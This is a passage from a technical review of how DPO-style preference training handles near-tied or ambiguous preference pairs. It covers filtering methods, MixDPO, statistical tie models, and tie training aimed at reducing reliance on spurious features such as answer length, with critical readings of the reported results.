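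For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them against a reference translation. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair. The two non-identical versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the higher-scoring one labelled chosen. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 of each for French to English. In both languages, and in a third test on Reddit summaries, the best model came from DPO on clear pairs alone. Models trained on both kinds stayed closer to the reference model but did worse at nearly every distance from it, so a smaller beta would probably not have made them perform as well.

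The regularising effect follows from the formula for a perfect DPO model. If annotators prefer each completion half the time, the model should keep the reference model's ratio between the two completions' probabilities, which means a margin of 0. In the translation data, that constraint applied to half of all pairs.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two completions' ratings, then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO separately on 5,000 pairs from each group. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell as the gap shrank. This implies that a close pair is less useful for training than a clear one, but not that adding close pairs to clear ones does harm.

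They also trained on 2,000 pairs with identical ratings. Llama's length-adjusted win rate fell from 3.7% to 2.7% when both completions were good and to 2.9% when both were bad, while Mistral 7B's rose from 2.4% to 4.2% with good pairs and 3.3% with bad ones. Both models evidently learned little from equally rated pairs with a single label.

The confidence filter that Gao, Alon and Metzler tested on simulated labels points the same way, since it helped when errors clustered on near-ties.

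### Pairs that are close and pairs that are hard

Some of the case for filtering concerns pairs that are not near-ties. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in a paper on the hidden risks of difficult examples, proposed SelectiveDPO, which drops the pairs with the highest validation DPO loss. A near-tie with a margin of 0 has a loss of 0.69, while a pair with a margin of −2 has a loss of 2.13. The filter therefore first removes pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels, whether those labels are wrong or just hard to learn.

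A near-tie can also have a high loss. If the model has learned to favour long answers and chance gave the label to the short one, the pair looks difficult even though there is nothing to get right. The rating gap and the model's margin therefore answer separate questions:

| | Model nearly indifferent | Model has a large margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| Completions close in quality | Little to correct | The model relies on something other than quality |
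| One completion clearly better | The model hasn't learned the difference | Already learned, or the model or the label is wrong |

*Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* (ICLR 2026) treats hard and ambiguous pairs together. It argues that ambiguous pairs can dominate the gradient when the reference model is poorly matched to human preferences. Its method, RAPPO, filters them out with a few added lines of code. Besides the helpfulness gain mentioned earlier, the paper reports a harmlessness figure of 0.357 on PKU-SafeRLHF, 21.0% below DPO's. Since the paper describes its gains as consistent, this figure presumably measures harm, so lower is better. In another comparison, three versions of RAPPO reached reward scores of 1.66 to 1.68, compared with 1.55 for DPO, and cut toxic output from 6.3% to between 2.3% and 2.6%. These results support removing some group of pairs, but they don't show whether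 those pairs hurt training because they were near-ties, had flipped labels or were too hard for the model.

SelectiveDPO's results were less consistent when a competing group, Pang and colleagues, tested it. On Llama 3 8B, its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.4%, compared with 16.8% for DPO, but its length-adjusted rate was slightly lower, at 8.9% compared with 9.4%. Longer answers would explain that combination. On the instruction-tuned version of the model, SelectiveDPO's length-adjusted rate was only 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for DPO. A gap that large suggests a failed training run more than an effect of how the method handles difficult pairs.

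### Using close pairs as examples

Pang and colleagues propose a compromise called MixDPO. It sorts pairs from the largest rating gap to the smallest, trains on the clear ones with DPO, and then uses supervised fine-tuning on the rest. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the chosen completion and ignores the rejected one. With a threshold of half a rating point, 7,387 of about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs go to supervised fine-tuning.

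The motive for fine-tuning is that DPO tends to lower the probability of both completions while the margin between them grows. Pang and colleagues link this problem to pairs of similar responses. Fine-tuning avoids it and also makes a random label much less harmful. If two answers are equally good, either is a fair example to imitate. But if both are bad, as in the burglary conversation from HH-RLHF, imitation teaches the wrong behaviour whichever one the annotator picked.

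| Model and benchmark | DPO | SelectiveDPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | 9.4% | 8.9% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 16.8% | 30.4% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 20.4% | 20.5% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | 5.1% | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | 10.0% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, MixDPO did worse than DPO with Llama and about the same with Mistral, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent across benchmarks. The DPO models also came from an earlier project, so differences in training settings may account for part of MixDPO's gains.

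In a cleaner comparison, Pang and colleagues kept the DPO stage identical and changed only what happened to the close pairs. Fine-tuning on these pairs gave a notably higher length-adjusted win rate than discarding them, while the raw win rate changed little. Sending more pairs to fine-tuning quickly reversed the benefit. The length-adjusted rate fell to 6.5% at a threshold of 1 and to 3.8% at 1.5, where about half of the data went to fine-tuning. The latter rate was almost the same as before preference training.

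The choice of pairs mattered too. When the researchers swapped the closest tenth of the pairs for the next closest tenth, the length-adjusted rate dropped from 14.4% to 8.7%, slightly below DPO's. They consider this robust because the result is still comparable to other methods, but the swap removed the entire length-adjusted advantage over DPO. That is a large effect given that an AI judge could easily have mixed up the ratings of the two groups.

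### Targets that vary by pair

A loss can also keep both completions and ask for a smaller margin when they are close. The reward-model loss for Llama 2, mentioned earlier, moves in this direction. With d set higher for stronger preferences, it is

−log sigmoid(m − d).

At m = 0, this gives a clear pair with d = 1 a weight of 0.73 and a slight preference with d = 0 a weight of 0.5. The slope is negative at every margin, so the loss has no stationary point at m = d. The slight preference therefore keeps pushing the margin up indefinitely, but with less weight than the clear one.

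Replacing IPO's fixed target with a separate target for each pair creates a real stopping point. With the loss (m − t)², setting t = 0 holds m at zero for a tie, and a larger t lets m grow further for a clear pair. This answers Rho's complaint about IPO's uniform target. Soft labels also set a target for each pair under the logistic loss. The GDPO loss, however, becomes constant at a preference of 50%, so an exact tie contributes no gradient.

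All such targets require an estimate of how much better one completion is than the other, and a judge that overrates long answers will turn some ties into confident targets.

### Making a tie a possible outcome

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for "about the same". Two old extensions add one, and Chen, Yang and colleagues put both into DPO.

The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that judges cannot perceive differences below some threshold a. A completion wins with probability

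P(A wins) = sigmoid(m − a), P(B wins) = sigmoid(−m − a),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The Davidson model, from 1970, keeps the ratio of the two win probabilities equal to the ratio of the completions' strengths, and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the win probabilities:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m) + 2v × e^(−m/2)),

where v sets how common ties are. Chen, Yang and colleagues chose a = log 3 and v = 1, so that equally good completions tie half the time. With v = 1 the Davidson formula simplifies to the square of sigmoid(m / 2). It behaves like a vote by two independent judges, each of whom sees half the margin, with a tie whenever they disagree.

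Training minimises the negative log-probability of the recorded outcome. For a tie, both models pull the margin towards zero, at different speeds.

| Loss on a tie | Pull at m = 1 | Pull at m = 2 | Pull at m = 4 | Curvature at m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with both labels, averaged | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.375 |
| Davidson | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.125 |

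The models also predict that a tie is the most likely verdict when the margin is within 0.85 of zero under Rao-Kupper, or within 1.39 under Davidson. A developer can compare these predictions with held-out judgments.

In the translation and summary experiments, both variants could train on ties without the loss of quality that plain DPO suffered, and the ties still kept the model closer to the reference. But plain DPO had received each tie as an ordinary win for the slightly better completion. Training it on ties labeled both ways would have been a fairer comparison, since that also creates a stationary point at a margin of zero. The summary data also contained no tie judgments, so the researchers used a DPO model's margins to pick one "tied" pair for each prompt. This selects pairs with margins near zero, which may include clear pairs that the model has not learned. PLC-DPO, which treats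 a tie as one possible state of a label, also depends on the model's margins.

### Tie training

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses ties for a different purpose, to stop a model from relying on spurious features, which correlate with quality in the training data but don't determine it. If better answers are usually longer, for example, a model can learn to favour length even when every label is correct. It will then make mistakes where longer answers are no better.

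Their analysis assumes that the model's log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, apart from normalisation, and that training only changes the weights on those features. Some features determine quality, and the rest are spurious. Margins stay small, so the gradient weight is close to 1/2 − m/4. Write μ for the average feature difference between chosen and rejected completions, Σ for the matrix of average products of these differences, and θ for the change in the weights. Setting the average gradient to zero gives

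Σ × θ = (2 / beta) × μ.

A spurious feature can gain weight because chosen completions have more of it on average, or because it correlates with a feature that determines quality and gets some of that feature's weight.

Suppose there is one feature for quality and one for length. The difference between the two completions in a pair has an average square of 1 for each feature, and the product of the quality and length differences averages 0.5. On average, chosen completions score 0.2 higher on quality and 0.15 higher on length. Leaving out the factor 2 / beta, the solution weights quality at 0.167 and length at 0.067. More pairs from the same source leave these averages unchanged, so they don't remove the weight on length.

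Tie training adds randomly labeled pairs that are equal in quality but differ in spurious features. The ties add nothing to μ, because each direction is equally common, and they add only to the spurious part of Σ. This raises the curvature of the loss along spurious directions without changing the loss function. In the example, if 30% of the pairs are ties with an average squared length difference of 5, the weight on length falls by about three quarters, to 0.017. The weight on quality rises to 0.191, close to the 0.2 that the model would learn if length did not vary.

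Moya and colleagues prove that, in this setting, ties never increase the overall size of the spurious weights, measured by how much those weights make the margins vary in the respective training data. They also prove that ties reduce this size when the ties vary along a direction the model uses. Both results require an additional stability condition. The ties don't have to be exact, as long as the differences in quality are small compared with the spurious differences.

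The claim that unlimited data leaves spurious weights in place is true only "generically", as the paper puts it. It fails, for example, when label probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with a reward that depends only on the quality features. A model with no spurious weight then matches those probabilities exactly, and ordinary DPO finds it with enough data. In the numerical example, this happens when chosen completions are ahead in length by exactly 0.1, the amount that the correlation with quality would produce by itself. Spurious weights persist only if there is some further cause, such as annotators who favour length or a model that measures quality imperfectly. Short training runs can also create spurious weights, because the first gradient step follows μ and so raises the weight on every feature that chosen completions have more of. Since developers usually make only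 one or a few passes over the data, ties may help even where the result about unlimited data does not apply.

### The hotel experiment

To test the method on a language model, Moya and colleagues invented a task in which a model recommends one of two hotels. Price, distance from the destination, star rating and amenities determine the right answer. The descriptions also include details that do not affect the answer, such as the building's age, the size of the lobby and the number of employees. In the training data, these irrelevant details were almost always better for the better hotel, with a correlation of 0.99.

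The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct for one pass of DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs. In the other runs, they added about 2,100 ties, which made up 30% of the data. "Informative" ties paired two hotels of nearly equal quality, gave one of them the best irrelevant details and the other the worst, and assigned the label at random. In a second kind of tie, the irrelevant details still followed the small difference in quality.

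| Training data | Same correlation as in training | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With less informative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

When better hotels had worse details, informative ties raised accuracy from 64% to 87%, at no cost on the original kind of test. Both kinds of tie improved accuracy by about 8 points when the details were unrelated to quality, so the extra contrast paid off mainly in the reversed test. (One figure needs care. The 74.0% for ordinary pairs is lower than both of its components in the paper's breakdown by correct answer, which is impossible for an overall accuracy.)

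A separate series of runs with five random seeds varied the share of ties in the data. Accuracy on the reversed test was 64.1% without ties, rose by 11.4 points with 10% ties, and reached 86.4% with 50% ties. The main result, 86.7% with 30% ties, is slightly higher than the average at 50%, so the true benefit at 30% may be a little smaller.

The tie-trained models also saw more data in total. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, reply that the type of tie made a 10-point difference with the same number of pairs. They also point to an experiment with a small neural network, whose accuracy on reversed data stayed near 25% as the number of ordinary pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000, but reached about 70% with 25% ties. This is good evidence that the ties themselves mattered.

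Training on ties did no harm in the hotel test but hurt translation. The hotel ties differed mainly in details the model should ignore, and the test only required choosing between two options. Two translations with similar scores can differ in many ways, some of which matter in other sentences, so holding the model near the reference on all of them limits what it can learn. The translation test also preserved the correlations in its training data, so it could show the harm from ties but hardly their main benefit. Whether tie training reduces flattery or padding in a large model's open-ended answers remains untested.

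### Ties from a biased judge

The hotel researchers knew the true quality of every option. With real completions, someone has to decide whether two are equally good, and a judge who overrates length will tend to call a tie between a good short answer and a worse long one.

Suppose the judge lets 100 extra words make up for one point of quality. Training with balanced labels on pairs the judge considers tied pulls the model's margin on them to zero, so the model learns the same trade-off. This reduces length bias if ordinary training would have let 40 words make up for a point, but increases it if the model would have required 300.

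The researchers accept most of this. They reply that tie training addresses models that learn the wrong thing from correct data. It does not repair a judge's errors or take a model beyond the best judgment available. But a developer can often use a careful judge for a few thousand ties even when only a quick one is practical for the main dataset. Training on the careful judge's ties would then reduce the model's reliance on features that impress only the quick judge.

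Thornley and colleagues also argue against inspecting each near-tie until one completion seems slightly better. A small bias is most likely to decide the verdict when nothing else separates the two completions, so the winners would tend to have the spurious feature. Random labels avoid this problem. Collecting pairs in which the better answer is shorter would push harder against a preference for length, but this approach works only for features that the developer can name, and too many such pairs would teach the model to dislike length. Ties stop pushing against a preference once the margin reaches zero, and a varied collection of them can also push against preferences for features that nobody has identified.

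If careful judgments are expensive, it helps to know which ties to pay for. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, start from the slope of the two-label loss. A tie with a margin of 0 exerts no push, so training on it changes nothing. They show that, if the spurious differences follow a suitable normal distribution, the expected benefit of a small amount of training on a tie is proportional to

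m × tanh(m / 2).

Under this rule, a tie with a margin of 2 is worth about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. Applying the rule requires only the margins of a model already trained on the ordinary pairs. In experiments that included language models, targeted selection reduced spurious reliance about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties.

Choosing the ties with the largest margins is riskier when a judge supplies the ties. A large margin can come from the model's reliance on length or from a real difference in quality that the judge missed, and the rule selects both kinds of pair. *Selective Tie Learning* reduces this risk by constructing its ties with a known transformation that changes the spurious features of a chosen completion and approximately preserves its quality. A developer who relies on judged ties could have a second person check the selected pairs, which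 is practical because the method is designed to need few of them.
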